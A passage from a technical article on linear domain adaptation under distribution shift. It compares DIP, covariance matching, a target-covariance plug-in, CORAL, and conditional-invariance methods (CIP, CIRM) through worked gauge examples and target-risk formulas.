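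(The article writes the last risk with a projection matrix of rank d − 1, which is algebraically the same.)

The second term for the source fit is its squared intercept error, which grows with the square of the shift u. DIP has no such term. Doubling u multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of L by four, so L depends only on the direction of the shift. The shift does not affect predictions from any slope that satisfies the constraint, and these predictions have the same joint distribution with Y in both domains. Least squares under this constraint therefore gives the same answer on source data as on labelled target data.

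The accuracy DIP loses depends on how well the shifted direction predicts Y. If the covariates' noise is uncorrelated with equal variances, L/S is the squared cosine of the angle between u and b. When u and b are perpendicular, L is zero and both DIP and the source fit reach the target optimum. When they are parallel, L equals S, and the directions DIP can still use do not help predict Y. For a random direction in d dimensions, the squared cosine averages 1/d, so the loss is usually small when there are many covariates. Chen and Bühlmann prove a version of this that holds with high probability.

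The formula for β_DIP also shows when DIP beats an unadjusted source fit. The excess target risks are

source fit: (β_sᵀΔ)²

DIP: (β_sᵀΔ)² / (ΔᵀΣ_s⁻¹Δ)

Unless β_sᵀΔ is zero, DIP has lower risk than the uncorrected source fit exactly when ΔᵀΣ_s⁻¹Δ, the squared shift relative to the spread of the covariates, is greater than 1. If the first of the two gauges reads 1 too high, this quantity is 2/3. DIP drops that gauge and uses slope (0, 1/2), so its risk is 1/2, while the source fit's is 4/9. If the gauge reads 2 too high, the source fit's risk rises to 7/9 and DIP's is still 1/2.

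### Example with three covariates, and recentring

In Chen and Bühlmann's anticausal example, two covariates equal Y plus noise and a third is pure noise. Y has variance 0.2, and each covariate's noise has variance 0.1. All three covariates have mean 1 in the source and −1 in the target. Here b = (1, 1, 0) and u = (2, 2, 2), so S = 4 and L = 8/3.

| Predictor | Slope | Intercept | Target risk |
|---|---|---|---|
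| Source fit | (2/5, 2/5, 0) | −4/5 | 2.600 |
| Causal predictor | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.200 |
| DIP with mean matching | (2/7, 2/7, −4/7) | 0 | 0.086 |
| Target optimum | (2/5, 2/5, 0) | 4/5 | 0.040 |

The causal predictor ignores the covariates because none of them causes Y, so its error is the full variance of Y. DIP does much better because it uses the third covariate to cancel the shift. That covariate contains no information about Y, but it shifted by the same amount as the other two, so DIP can subtract it. The subtraction also adds the third covariate's noise, which is why DIP does not reach 0.040.

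The rule for choosing λ works acceptably here. The full constraint more than doubles the source error, from 0.040 to 0.086, so an analyst who knew the exact risks would stop at a λ of about 0.26, where the target risk is 0.091.

The example leaves out a simpler correction, which is to keep β_s and recompute the intercept as E_s[Y] − β_sᵀμ_t = 4/5. This recentred source fit is the target optimum, with a risk of 0.040. This result follows from the risk formulas already given and is not one of Chen and Bühlmann's. It assumes that the mean of Y and its covariance with X are the same in both domains, that the covariates have the same covariance matrix in both, and that the analyst knows μ_t. The assumptions of Chen and Bühlmann's theorem guarantee the first two conditions, so under them recentring always reaches the optimum and DIP never does better.

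Estimating μ_t by averaging over m unlabelled target cases adds β_sᵀΣ_tβ_s/m to the expected risk. In this example the increase is 0.16/m. With only four cases, the total expected risk is 0.080, still below the risk of DIP with exact means.

If the mean of Y moves, recentring fails much as DIP does. In the causal example it would give a risk of 16.2.

DIP has an advantage when the size of the shift varies enough from case to case. Suppose that each target case in the three-covariate example has its own shift from the source mean along (1, 1, 1), with average −2 and standard deviation s. DIP's slopes sum to zero, so its risk stays at 0.086. The recentred source fit has slopes that sum to 4/5, so its risk becomes 0.040 + 0.64s², which is higher than DIP's once s exceeds about 0.27. Recentring corrects the intercept for the average shift but doesn't remove the error caused by variation around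 that average.

### Covariance matching

If the intervention changes only variances, mean matching has no effect. The source and target covariate means are equal, so every β satisfies βᵀμ_s = βᵀμ_t and DIP returns the source fit, even though the best slope has usually changed.

Ha and Chen therefore match second moments. Their version, DIP-cov, is least squares on centred source data subject to

βᵀ(Σ_t − Σ_s)β = 0

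The left side is the difference between the variance of the prediction in the target and in the source. When the target is the source plus an independent shock, Σ_t − Σ_s is positive semidefinite, meaning that the shock cannot reduce the variance of any combination of covariates. The constraint then forces (Σ_t − Σ_s)β = 0, so the predictor avoids every direction that the shock reaches. Let the columns of Q be an orthonormal basis of the slopes that satisfy this. The solution is

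β_DIP = Q(QᵀΣ_sQ)⁻¹Qᵀc_s

In practice, the analyst must estimate the shifted directions from sample covariance matrices. Ha and Chen subtract one domain's matrix from the other's and take the r eigenvectors of the difference whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value, where r is the assumed number of shocks. A weak shock is hard to distinguish from sampling error. In their guarantee for a refinement of this estimator, the number of unlabelled records needed from each domain grows with the number of covariates and with the inverse square of a measure of the weakest shock's strength.

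The exact solution is discontinuous at zero shock. Any nonzero shock, however small, removes a direction completely, but with no shock the constraint disappears. An analyst who sets r = 1 when nothing has shifted will still discard a direction, and sampling error will determine which one.

### The target-covariance plug-in

When the shock reaches only the covariates, there is no need to discard anything. Since c_t = c_s, the target-covariance plug-in

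β = Σ_t⁻¹c_s

is the target optimum. Source outcomes supply c_s and unlabelled target covariates supply Σ_t. Ha and Chen mention this estimator in a remark and call it naive, but under this assumption it estimates the best slope without any target outcomes. With the recentred intercept, the full prediction is

E_s[Y] + c_sᵀΣ_t⁻¹(x − μ_t)

and it corrects for shifts in means and covariances together.

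Take the two gauges and add a shock along (3, 1). Each target case has a random disturbance z with mean zero and variance 2, which adds 3z to the first reading and z to the second. Y is untouched. The covariances become

Σ_t = [[2 + 18, 1 + 6], [1 + 6, 2 + 2]] = [[20, 7], [7, 4]]

Covariance matching requires 3β₁ + β₂ = 0. Among the slopes that satisfy this, least squares on the source picks (−1/7, 3/7). The negative weight on the first gauge uses it to subtract the disturbance from the second. For the plug-in, the determinant of Σ_t is 80 − 49 = 31, and

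Σ_t⁻¹c_s = (1/31) [[4, −7], [−7, 20]] (1, 1)ᵀ = (−3/31, 13/31)

| Predictor | Slope | Target risk |
|---|---|---|
| Source fit | (1/3, 1/3) | 3.889 |
| Covariance matching | (−1/7, 3/7) | 0.714 |
| Plug-in (target optimum) | (−3/31, 13/31) | 0.677 |

The source fit has a far higher risk than ignoring both gauges, which has a risk of 1. The plug-in leaves a little of the disturbance in its prediction, since 3(−3/31) + 13/31 = 4/31, and this lets it average out more of the gauges' own errors.

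All three predictors minimize the same criterion with different values of λ:

E_s[(Y − βᵀX)²] + λβᵀ(Σ_t − Σ_s)β

Setting λ = 0 gives the source fit, and letting λ go to infinity gives covariance matching. At λ = 1 the criterion equals Var(Y) − 2βᵀc_s + βᵀΣ_tβ, which is exactly the target risk when c_t = c_s, and its minimizer is the plug-in. How much this matters depends on the strength of the shock:

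| Variance of z | Source fit | Covariance matching | Plug-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.511 | 0.714 | 0.455 |
| 2 | 3.889 | 0.714 | 0.677 |
| 20 | 35.889 | 0.714 | 0.710 |

For weak shocks, covariance matching has a higher risk than the uncorrected source fit, until the variance of z passes 3/14, or about 0.21. For strong shocks, it is nearly as good as the plug-in. It is least useful when shocks affect every direction. If each gauge receives its own independent shock of variance 1, only a zero slope satisfies (Σ_t − Σ_s)β = 0, and its risk is 1, compared with 0.556 for the source fit and 0.500 for the plug-in, which has slope (1/4, 1/4).

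The plug-in is more efficient than covariance matching but relies on a stronger assumption. It requires the covariance between X and Y to be unchanged in every direction, while covariance matching requires this only in the directions it keeps. This difference becomes decisive if the same shock also affects Y.

The plug-in is also noisier in small samples. In ordinary least squares, the errors in the estimated covariance matrix and in the estimated covariance with Y come from the same records and largely cancel. If Y were an exact linear function of X, least squares would recover it exactly, while the plug-in would still be off because its two estimates come from different records. If nothing has shifted, the gauge model is Gaussian with known means, and the analyst knows Σ_t exactly, the expected excess risk is 8/(3n) for the plug-in and about 2/(3n) for least squares. With 100 source records,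 the difference is only 0.02, so the plug-in is still a good choice against a shock as large as the one above, but a poor default when the covariance matrices hardly differ.

None of these corrections is safe if the assumed direction of causation is wrong. In the causal twin of the gauge model, the same shock produces the same target covariates but passes through to Y. The source fit stays optimal, with a risk of 0.333, compared with 3.545 for the plug-in and 4.270 for covariance matching. An analyst with only source data and target covariates sees the same Gaussian distributions under both models.

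### Matching variances, quantiles and whole distributions

The requirement that predictions match can take other forms. Chen and Bühlmann define several for use when a mean shift is not the whole story:

- DIP-std requires the prediction to have the same standard deviation in source and target.
- DIP-std+ requires the same mean, standard deviation and 25% quantile.
- DIP-MMD requires the maximum mean discrepancy between the two distributions of the prediction to be zero. This distance is the largest difference between the two averages of any function in a chosen class. With the Gaussian kernel that they use, it is zero only if the distributions are identical.

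The last two have no closed-form solution, so Chen and Bühlmann add the constraints as penalties and minimize numerically. They don't prove separate risk guarantees for these versions, but argue that the analysis would be similar when the constraint suits the intervention.

Matching the standard deviation imposes the same equation as Ha and Chen's covariance constraint, βᵀ(Σ_t − Σ_s)β = 0. Matching can miss a better slope when the target has more variance in one direction and less in another, because the changes can cancel. In an earlier gauge example, the error variance rose from 1 to 3/2 on the first gauge and fell from 1 to 1/2 on the second. The constraint becomes β₁² = β₂², which the source slope (1/3, 1/3) already satisfies, so DIP-std keeps that slope. If the variables are Gaussian, the source fit's prediction has the same distribution in both domains, so DIP-MMD doesn't change the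 fit either. Both methods therefore miss the optimal target slope, (2/11, 6/11), which the plug-in gives. Requiring (Σ_t − Σ_s)β = 0 instead would be worse, since it would eliminate both gauges.

A perfect match can also hide a serious error. Chen and Bühlmann devised the estimator DIPAbs to warn of this. In their three-covariate example, it takes absolute values of the covariates before fitting and matching means. The covariates are centred on 1 in the source and −1 in the target, and the two distributions are mirror images. Their absolute values therefore have the same distribution in both domains, so every slope satisfies the mean-matching constraint.

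In the source, most readings are positive, so taking absolute values changes little and the fit has a low risk of 0.044. In the target, most readings are negative, so a higher value of Y makes the absolute readings smaller and the prediction falls when it should rise. The predictor's target risk is 0.667, more than three times that of predicting zero for every case. Matching whole distributions instead of means would not have prevented this. The danger is greater with a neural network because it can represent a much wider range of transformations.

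According to Chen and Bühlmann, matching works if it ensures that the transformed covariates have the same distribution in both domains for each value of Y. DIPAbs violates this condition. But from unlabelled target data, an analyst can estimate only the overall distribution of the transformed covariates. In the linear model with a mean shift on the covariates, equal average predictions guarantee the condition. Outside such a model, an analyst needs a separate reason to believe it holds.

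### Several sources, and covariates that cause Y

When there are several sources, DIP can pair each one with the target, giving one predictor per source. These predictors avoid different directions and can have different target risks. Chen and Bühlmann show that, under the assumptions of their theorem, each predictor's risk in its own source equals its risk in the target, again because the shift does not change the joint distribution of the prediction and Y. The analyst can therefore choose the predictor with the lowest source risk without needing target outcomes.

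Suppose the first gauge reads too high in the target relative to source A. Relative to source B, the first gauge reads too high and the second too low by the same amount. With source A, DIP must drop the first gauge, and its risk is 1/2. With source B, DIP requires β₁ = β₂, which the ordinary slope (1/3, 1/3) satisfies, and its risk is 1/3. Comparing the source risks selects B. The best source is the one whose difference from the target affects a direction that matters little for predicting Y, and it need not be the source closest to the target.

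With limited data, averaging predictions across sources can work better than choosing one source. Chen and Bühlmann weight each source's prediction in proportion to exp(−η R_m), where R_m is its source risk and a larger η puts more weight on the source with the lowest risk. A large source that is less well matched may still get some weight because its estimates are less noisy. The plug-in doesn't require choosing a source. If shocks affect only the covariates, every source has the same covariance between X and Y, so the analyst can pool the estimates.

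Source risk is valid for ranking predictors only if the assumptions hold, and it doesn't test them. In the causal example, DIP's source risk is only 0.333, even though DIP fails in the target. An intervention on Y also breaks the equality.

Chen and Bühlmann also adapt DIP to mixed prediction when the analyst knows which covariates are causes and which are effects. The method first regresses Y and the effects of Y on the known causes, using source data. It then applies ordinary DIP to the residuals, which form an anticausal problem, and adds back the part of the prediction explained by the causes. Shifts in the causes can then change the prediction, as they should, because the matching constraint applies only to the residuals. If there is no intervention on Y and no hidden confounding, the target risk has the same form as in the anticausal theorem and is at most that of the causal predictor.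 The first step is the difficult one, because if the analyst missorts the covariates, the matching constraint again applies to a shift in the outcome.

### Correlation alignment and later regression methods

Covariance alignment became popular in machine learning through classification. Sun, Feng and Saenko (2015), in *Return of Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation*, proposed correlation alignment, or CORAL, which transforms the source covariates so that their covariance matrix equals the target's. The method first whitens them, removing their correlations and giving them unit variance, and then recolours them with the target covariance:

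X* = Σ_t^{1/2} Σ_s^{−1/2} X

An ordinary classifier trained on X* and the source labels can then be applied directly to the target. In the paper's experiments on recognizing objects in images and judging the sentiment of reviews, this approach outperformed many more complicated methods.

CORAL aligns the same matrices as the plug-in but gives a different regression. Least squares on X* has slope

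Σ_t^{−1/2} Σ_s^{−1/2} c_s

whereas the plug-in has Σ_t⁻¹c_s. With a single covariate, CORAL multiplies the source slope by the ratio of the standard deviations, and the plug-in multiplies it by the ratio of the variances. Suppose that the standard deviation doubles in the target. If this happened because the sensor now reports twice the value, signal and noise alike, the best slope is half the source slope, and CORAL is right. If it happened because of added noise, the best slope is a quarter of the source slope, and the plug-in is right. The covariance matrices are the same in the two cases.

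For the gauges with the (3, 1) shock, CORAL's formula gives a slope of about (0.045, 0.325) and a target risk of 0.927. This is much lower than 3.889 but barely better than ignoring the gauges, because CORAL treats the extra variance as a stretched version of the original readings, but it is noise.

Some newer methods start from the least-squares formula. *DARE-GRAM* (Nejjar, Wang and Fink, 2023) trains a neural network whose last layer is a linear regression on learned features. The least-squares solution contains the inverse of the features' Gram matrix, the matrix of their sums of products, so the method aligns the source and target inverses rather than the features themselves. It limits the alignment to a selected subspace because small eigenvalues make an inverse unstable. The method achieved the best results at the time on three regression benchmarks. The aim is to learn features for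 which Σ_s and Σ_t agree where the regression needs them to, so that the source slope needs no correction. Equal matrices ensure this only if the features also have the same covariance with Y in both domains, which target covariates alone cannot confirm.

Sim and Kim (2026), in *WhiteCon*, object that DARE-GRAM requires the analyst to tune the size of that subspace. They whiten the features of each domain separately, so that both covariance matrices become the identity, and use labels for 5% of the target cases. Their method outperformed the methods they compared it with at estimating head poses and object positions from images. Sun and colleagues had advised against whitening both domains because source and target data may lie in different subspaces. But for plain least squares with invertible covariance matrices, whitening both with symmetric square roots gives the same predictions as CORAL,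 because applying the same invertible linear change to the covariates in both domains doesn't affect least-squares predictions.

That equivalence also weakens the theoretical case for *WhiteCon*. Sim and Kim argue that whitening improves regression by reducing the variance of the coefficients. But in ordinary least squares, rescaling a covariate rescales its coefficient inversely and leaves the prediction unchanged, so a smaller coefficient variance does not by itself mean a smaller prediction error. Any gain has to come from aligning the domains, from the target labels and the method's other penalties, or from easier training of the network.

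*Moment-Based Domain Adaptation* (2020) builds the alignment into partial least squares, a regression method for many correlated covariates. Partial least squares constructs a few combinations of covariates one at a time, choosing each for its high covariance with Y, and regresses Y on them. The 2020 version also penalizes each combination by an upper bound on the absolute difference between its source and target variances. It computes the bound from the eigenvectors of the difference between the source and target covariance matrices. One way to obtain such a bound is to take the absolute value of each eigenvalue. An increase in variance in one direction can then no longer cancel a decrease in another, as it did when one gauge became worse and the other better.

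*Transfer Learning for Tonal Noise Prediction in VRF Units* (2026) uses domain-invariant partial least squares to predict the noise of air-conditioning units from thermodynamic and vibration measurements. The domains differ in how far a vapour-injection valve is open, and there are no noise labels for the target settings. Opening the valve changes the unit's thermodynamic state, which may change how much noise it makes. If so, some of the shifted covariates are causes of the outcome, and a penalty that discourages the regression from using them could remove the variation needed to predict the noise.

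## When the outcome itself is shifted: conditional invariance

DIP and recentring both use the source mean of Y as the target mean, which is safe only if interventions do not shift Y. If a hospital starts admitting sicker patients, the average outcome changes, and so does every measurement that depends on it. If the instruments have also drifted, unlabelled target covariates show only the combined effect of the two changes.

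### One covariate distribution, many possible outcomes

Chen and Bühlmann show with a single covariate that the problem can be unsolvable. Their target domain follows

Y = ε_Y + a_Y

X = 2Y + ε_X + a_X

where ε_Y has variance 1, ε_X has variance 0.1, and both are Gaussian. The variance of X is 4 + 0.1 = 4.1. (The article prints 1.1, which does not follow from its equations.) Suppose the analyst observes that X has mean 3 in the target. At least three interventions could explain it:

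| Shift added to X | Shift added to Y | Best prediction of Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 + 0.488(x − 3) |
| 1 | 1 | 1 + 0.488(x − 3) |
| 3 | 0 | 0.488(x − 3) |

In all three cases X is Gaussian with mean 3 and variance 4.1, so we cannot distinguish them from target covariates alone, however many we observe. The slopes are the same, but the intercepts differ by up to 1.5. A predictor halfway between the extremes would have an excess risk of 0.75², or about 0.56, in the first and last cases, while the target optimum has a risk of only 0.024. Any other pair of shifts with a_X + 2a_Y = 3 fits the data equally well, so the possible error has no upper limit.

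### What an outcome shift does to DIP

Let α_s and α_t be the constants that interventions add to the equation of Y in source and target. In an anticausal model with mean shifts only, Chen and Bühlmann prove that the target risk of DIP is

σ_Y² / (1 + S − L′) + (α_s − α_t)²

S is the signal-to-noise ratio defined earlier. L′ is the part of S that DIP loses, calculated like L but with u replaced by u + b(α_s − α_t), because both shifts now move the covariate means. The second term of the formula appears for the same reason as in the causal example: DIP keeps the average prediction at the source mean of Y. The target optimum still has risk σ_Y²/(1 + S), since a mean shift changes only the intercept of the optimal predictor.

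Their example has two covariates, X1 equal to Y plus noise and X2 equal to −Y plus noise. Y has variance 0.2 and each covariate's noise has variance 0.1. Interventions add 1 to all three equations in the source and −1 in the target. The mean of Y therefore falls from 1 to −1 and the mean of X1 from 2 to −2. The mean of X2 stays at 0 because the direct shift to X2 cancels the effect of the shift in Y.

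| Predictor | Slope | Intercept | Target risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIP | (0, −2/3) | 1 | 4.066 |
| Causal predictor | (0, 0) | 0 | 1.200 |
| Source fit | (2/5, −2/5) | 1/5 | 0.200 |
| Target optimum | (2/5, −2/5) | −1/5 | 0.040 |

DIP drops X1, whose mean has shifted, and keeps X2, whose mean is unchanged. Its predictions average 1 in both domains, but Y averages −1 in the target, so the bias adds 2² = 4 to the risk. Recentring the source fit on the source mean of Y would be no better, with a risk of 4.040. The uncorrected source fit does much better than either because its predictions fall with the covariates. They average −0.6 in the target, only 0.4 above the true mean.

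### Conditionally invariant components

To separate a shift in Y from a shift in the covariates, the analyst needs a measurement that responds to Y in the same way in every environment. A conditionally invariant component is such a measurement, a combination of covariates whose distribution given Y stays the same even if the distribution of Y changes. Chen and Bühlmann take the idea from Gong and colleagues and from Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen.

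In the anticausal model with mean shifts, write a_m for the constants added to the covariates' equations in source m, and a_t for those in the target. Then

X = M(bY + a_m + ε_X), with M = (I − B)⁻¹

Given Y, only the term vᵀMa_m in a combination vᵀX can vary between environments. The combination is conditionally invariant if this term is the same in all of them. Two assumptions ensure that such combinations exist and can be identified from labelled sources.

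The first is that the differences between the source interventions, a_2 − a_1, a_3 − a_1 and so on, do not span the d-dimensional covariate space, so there is at least one direction in which the sources do not differ. This is always true when there are no more sources than covariates.

The second assumption is that a_t − a_1 lies in the span of those differences, which means the target shifts the covariates only in directions that vary across the sources. Otherwise, a combination of covariates that is stable across the sources could shift in the target. Adding sources makes this assumption more plausible, but each new direction of variation leaves fewer invariant combinations to predict with.

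If at least two independent combinations are invariant and respond to Y, their means must imply the same shift in Y. Two trustworthy gauges, for instance, should rise by the same amount. Comparing the implied shifts in unlabelled target data therefore gives a partial check of invariance.

### The conditional invariance penalty

The conditional invariance penalty (CIP) looks for these combinations with labelled data from several sources and uses nothing from the target. It minimizes the average squared error over the sources, subject to

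E_m[βᵀX | Y] = E_1[βᵀX | Y] for every source m

DIP compares the average prediction in the source with the average prediction in the target. CIP instead compares average predictions across sources, using cases with the same outcome. In the linear model, CIP's constraint reduces to βᵀM(a_m − a_1) = 0, so CIP discards every direction in which the sources' covariate interventions differ.

With finite data, Chen and Bühlmann replace the constraint with a penalty. They regress the covariates on Y within each source and penalize differences between sources in the average residual of βᵀX. The regression has no intercept, because an intercept would always make the average residual zero. As with DIP, they also define versions that match standard deviations, quantiles or whole distributions, but give no separate guarantees for them.

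### Conditional invariant residual matching

CIP can be wasteful. With ten sources it may discard nine directions, although the target differs from any one source in only one. Conditional invariant residual matching (CIRM), Chen and Bühlmann's own proposal, uses CIP only to account for the outcome shift and then matches covariates as DIP does. It has three steps:

1. Build a proxy for Y. Run CIP on all the sources and compute P = β_CIPᵀX for every case, including the target cases.
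2. Remove Y from the covariates. Compute ϑ = Cov(X, Y)/Cov(P, Y) from source data, with Y centred within each source. The product ϑP contains the same multiple of Y as X does, so X − ϑP contains none.
3. Match what is left. Fit least squares of Y on X in one source m, subject to βᵀ(X − ϑP) having the same mean in that source and in the target.

The residual appears only in the constraint, and the final predictor uses X itself. Because the proxy is conditionally invariant, the constraint reduces to βᵀM(a_m − a_t) = 0, the same constraint DIP would impose if Y had not shifted.

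In the two-gauge example, let source A be the original model, and let the first gauge read 1 too high in source B. In the target, the mean of Y has risen by 3 and the first gauge reads 3 too low, so the first gauge still averages 0 and the second averages 3. DIP drops the second gauge because its mean has changed, which leaves only the faulty first gauge.

Comparing sources A and B at equal values of Y shows that only the first gauge is unstable, so CIP drops it and gives the proxy P = X2/2. Each gauge has covariance 1 with Y, and P has covariance 1/2 with Y, so ϑ = (2, 2) and the residuals are X1 − X2 and 0. The mean of X1 − X2 falls from 0 in source A to −3 in the target, so CIRM also drops the first gauge.

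| Predictor | Slope | Intercept | Target risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIP | (1/2, 0) | 0 | 9.500 |
| Source fit | (1/3, 1/3) | 0 | 4.333 |
| CIP and CIRM | (0, 1/2) | 0 | 2.750 |
| Target optimum | (1/3, 1/3) | 2 | 0.333 |

With only two gauges and one unstable direction, CIP and CIRM coincide. They select the right gauge, but their risk is more than eight times the optimal risk.

### The target risks of CIP and CIRM

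Chen and Bühlmann's theorem gives both risks exactly. Let α_m be the outcome intervention in source m, ᾱ the average of these over the sources, and D their variance across the sources. (The printed definition of ᾱ averages the covariate interventions by mistake. The proof uses the outcome interventions.) Let the columns of Q be an orthonormal basis of the directions orthogonal to all the differences a_m − a_1, and define

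q = bᵀQ(QᵀΩQ)⁻¹Qᵀb

This measures how strongly the invariant combinations respond to Y relative to their noise. With V = σ_Y² + D, the target risks are

CIP: V/(1 + Vq) + [(α_t − ᾱ)² − D]/(1 + Vq)²

CIRM: σ_Y²/(1 + S − L) + (α_t − α_m)²/(1 + S − L)²

CIRM's first term is the risk DIP would have without an outcome shift, except that L now depends only on the covariate interventions. Its second term is DIP's outcome-shift penalty divided by (1 + S − L)². If the usable covariates are highly informative about Y, this divisor is large and the penalty is close to zero. For the gauges, S − L is 1, so the penalty falls from 9 under DIP to 9/4 under CIRM.

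CIP's formula contains V instead of σ_Y² because CIP pools sources whose outcome means may differ. The extra spread D makes Y more variable in the pooled data, so least squares shrinks its predictions less. The second term is negative when the target's outcome mean is closer to the average of the source means than the source means themselves typically are. Varied outcome means among the sources can therefore be useful. If the mean of Y were −3 in source A and 3 in source B, D would be 9, CIP's slope on the second gauge would rise from 1/2 to 10/11, and its target risk would fall from 2.750 to 0.909.

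When the outcome has not shifted, CIRM's advantage over CIP is that it discards fewer directions in the covariates. Suppose there are 100 covariates with uncorrelated errors of equal variance, and 11 sources with interventions in random directions. CIP discards 10 directions and loses, on average, a tenth of the signal-to-noise ratio, while CIRM discards one direction and loses about a hundredth. Chen and Bühlmann prove high-probability bounds of this form, with looser constants.

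CIRM's risk within source m equals only the first term, so it leaves out the error due to the outcome shift. Source risk could be used to choose among DIP predictors when Y was not intervened on, but with CIRM it can lead to choosing a source whose outcome mean is far from the target's.

### Why some dependence on the outcome shift remains

Least squares pulls predictions towards the source mean of Y. With CIRM's slope, a one-unit rise in Y raises the average prediction by only (S − L)/(1 + S − L). In the gauge example, Y rose by 3 and the average prediction rose by 1.5. This shrinkage is optimal in the source, but in the target it pulls predictions towards the wrong mean.

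A deeper obstacle is that the two assumptions about the interventions allow b, the vector of effects of Y on the covariates, to lie in the span of the source differences. If it does, a shift in Y cannot be distinguished from a covariate shift that the assumptions permit, and the one-covariate ambiguity returns. For example, if the sources had differed by an equal bias on both gauges, the only invariant combination would be X1 − X2, which contains no information about Y. CIP would give a slope of zero, and CIRM could not compute ϑ because Cov(P, Y) would be zero.

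If b lies outside the span, Chen and Bühlmann show how to remove the dependence. Their variant CIRMI adds the constraint that the prediction error Y − βᵀX be uncorrelated with Y in the source. This rules out shrinkage, so predictions move one for one with Y, and the target risk becomes

σ_Y²/(S − L)

whatever the outcome shift. The cost is a higher risk when Y has not moved. Comparing the two formulas, CIRMI beats CIRM when (α_t − α_m)² exceeds σ_Y²[1 + 1/(S − L)], that is, when the mean of Y has moved by somewhat more than one standard deviation. For the gauges it gives slope (0, 1) and a risk of 1, compared with 2.750 for CIRM.

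The same condition permits a simpler correction, which follows from the model although Chen and Bühlmann do not propose it. An invariant combination vᵀX that responds to Y reveals how far the mean of Y has moved:

E_t[Y] − E_m[Y] = vᵀ(μ_t − μ_m)/(vᵀMb)

The denominator is the slope from regressing vᵀX on Y in any source. Mean shifts leave the best slope unchanged, so the analyst can keep the source fit and recentre it on the new mean of Y. In the gauge example, the second gauge has risen by 3, so the mean of Y has too. The intercept is 3 − (0 + 3)/3 = 2, which gives the target optimum, a risk of 0.333. Estimating the target means from n unlabelled cases adds only 0.67/n to the expected risk. The advantage over discarding directions again depends on the interventions being pure mean shifts.

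### When some covariates are causes

Conditional invariance is poorly suited to covariates that cause Y. In Chen and Bühlmann's mixed example, X1 causes Y, and X2 and X3 are effects of Y. Y equals X1 plus any intervention on Y, with no noise of its own, and X2 and X3 each equal Y plus noise of variance 0.1. Interventions shift X1, X2 and Y in the sources, but not X3. In the first source they add 1 to each of the three shifted variables, and in many further sources they are random. The target has no interventions.

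The causal predictor, X1, has a target risk of 0.000, compared with 0.100 for CIP, 1.000 for CIRM and about 4 for DIP. CIP excludes X1 because, for a given Y, X1 depends on how much of Y came from the intervention. This leaves only X3, which is noisy. CIRM, run on the first source, gives X1 the correct slope but keeps that source's intercept of 1, which is wrong for the target. Ordinary least squares on the pooled sources does as well as CIP, so neither CIP nor CIRM improves on it.

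Chen and Bühlmann acknowledge that the causal predictor scores perfectly partly because their design has no intervention on Y in the target. An outcome shift larger than about 0.32 would raise the causal predictor's risk above CIP's.

The residual method that adapts DIP to mixed prediction also repairs CIP and CIRM. It requires a rough causal order: which covariates are effects of Y, direct or indirect (X_D), and which are causes of Y or of those effects (X_P). The residuals from the source regressions on X_P are

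Y_r = Y − γᵀX_P

X_r = X_D − ΓᵀX_P

If no hidden common cause links X_P to Y or X_D, then γ contains the causal coefficients and Γ contains the total effects of X_P on X_D, including those that pass through Y. Subtracting them removes every influence of the causes, along with any shift in them. What remains satisfies

X_r = B_D X_r + b_D Y_r + a_D + ε_D

Y_r = a_Y + ε_Y

in which Y_r has no causes among the covariates. B_D and b_D are the parts of B and b that belong to the effects of Y. The analyst applies CIP or CIRM to these residuals instead of DIP, and adds γᵀX_P back as before.

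In the example, Y − X1 equals the intervention on Y, and X3 − X1 equals that intervention plus noise. The mean of X3 − X1 is 1 in the first source and 0 in the target, so the target has no intervention on Y and the correct prediction is X1. An analyst who knows the causal order can infer this from the data without assuming it. Chen and Bühlmann leave open the general mixed problem, in which the causal order is unknown.

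### Conditional invariance from one source

CIP needs several sources because it learns what is unstable from the differences between them. One source can be enough if the analyst has measured the unstable factor. In *Invariant Feature Extraction Through Conditional Independence and the Optimal Transport Barycenter Problem*, Bounos, Groisman and colleagues (2025) consider variables Z, such as age or medical history, that may affect both the covariates X and the outcome Y. They assume that the distribution of X given Y and Z is the same in every domain, while the relation between Y and Z may change. They look for features of X that are independent of Z given Y.

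In their example, Y and Z have variance 1 and a correlation ρ that differs between domains, and

X1 = Z + noise

X2 = Y − Z + noise

The sum X1 + X2 equals Y plus noise, so it does not depend on Z once Y is known. Suppose both noise variances are 0.1 and ρ is 0.9 in the source. Least squares then gives the slope (0.875, 0.625), with a source risk of 0.150. If ρ is 0 in the target, the risk of this slope rises to 0.319. Regression on the sum has a risk of 0.167 in both domains, and the target optimum has a risk of 0.160.

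For Gaussian variables, a linear feature is independent of Z given Y exactly when it is uncorrelated with the residual from regressing Z on Y. The best invariant features are the leading eigenvectors of an explicit matrix. The analyst needs to measure Z only in the source domain, and can replace an unmeasured Z with other contextual variables if they carry enough information about it. If the distribution of Y also changes, the analyst still has to learn the new one, because the method guarantees only that the distribution of the features given Y stays the same.

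### Class proportions and label-flipping features

When the outcome is a category, an outcome shift is a change in class proportions. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025) correct for it with conditionally invariant components in *Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation*. A classifier built on such components has the same error rates within each true class in every domain. Suppose it labels as positive 80% of actual positives and 20% of actual negatives in the sources, and 62% of all cases in the target. The target's share of positives p then solves 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.62, so p = 0.7. This corresponds to estimating the mean of Y from a conditionally invariant component when Y is continuous.

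Importance-weighted CIP weights each source record by the ratio of target to source proportions for its class, then refits CIP. It assumes that useful conditionally invariant components exist across all sources and the target. Under the structural models that Wu and colleagues consider, its target risk differs from that of the best conditionally invariant classifier only by finite-sample error. It discards whatever is not conditionally invariant, which may include useful features.

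DIP avoids that loss but can rely on a label-flipping feature, which Wu and colleagues define as one whose correlation with some class has opposite signs in source and target. The absolute readings in Chen and Bühlmann's DIPAbs example behave this way for a numerical outcome. Suppose the first gauge is wired backwards in the target, so that it reads −Y + e1. With Gaussian variables, its distribution is unchanged. Requiring the prediction to have the same distribution in both domains forces β₁β₂ = 0, so DIP may use either gauge but not both. Both choices satisfy this constraint and have a source risk of 1/2, so DIP has no basis for choosing between them. In the target, the intact gauge still has a risk of 1/2, but the reversed one has a risk of 5/2, which is worse than ignoring both gauges.

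A conditionally invariant component can break this tie. If earlier sources have shown that the second gauge is reliable, the analyst can compare the two gauges' covariance across domains. It is 1 in the source and −1 in the target, so the analyst can see the reversal without any target outcomes. Wu and colleagues' JointDIP applies this idea by matching the joint distribution of the learned features and the invariant components across domains. They prove under structural models that it reduces the chance of selecting label-flipping features.

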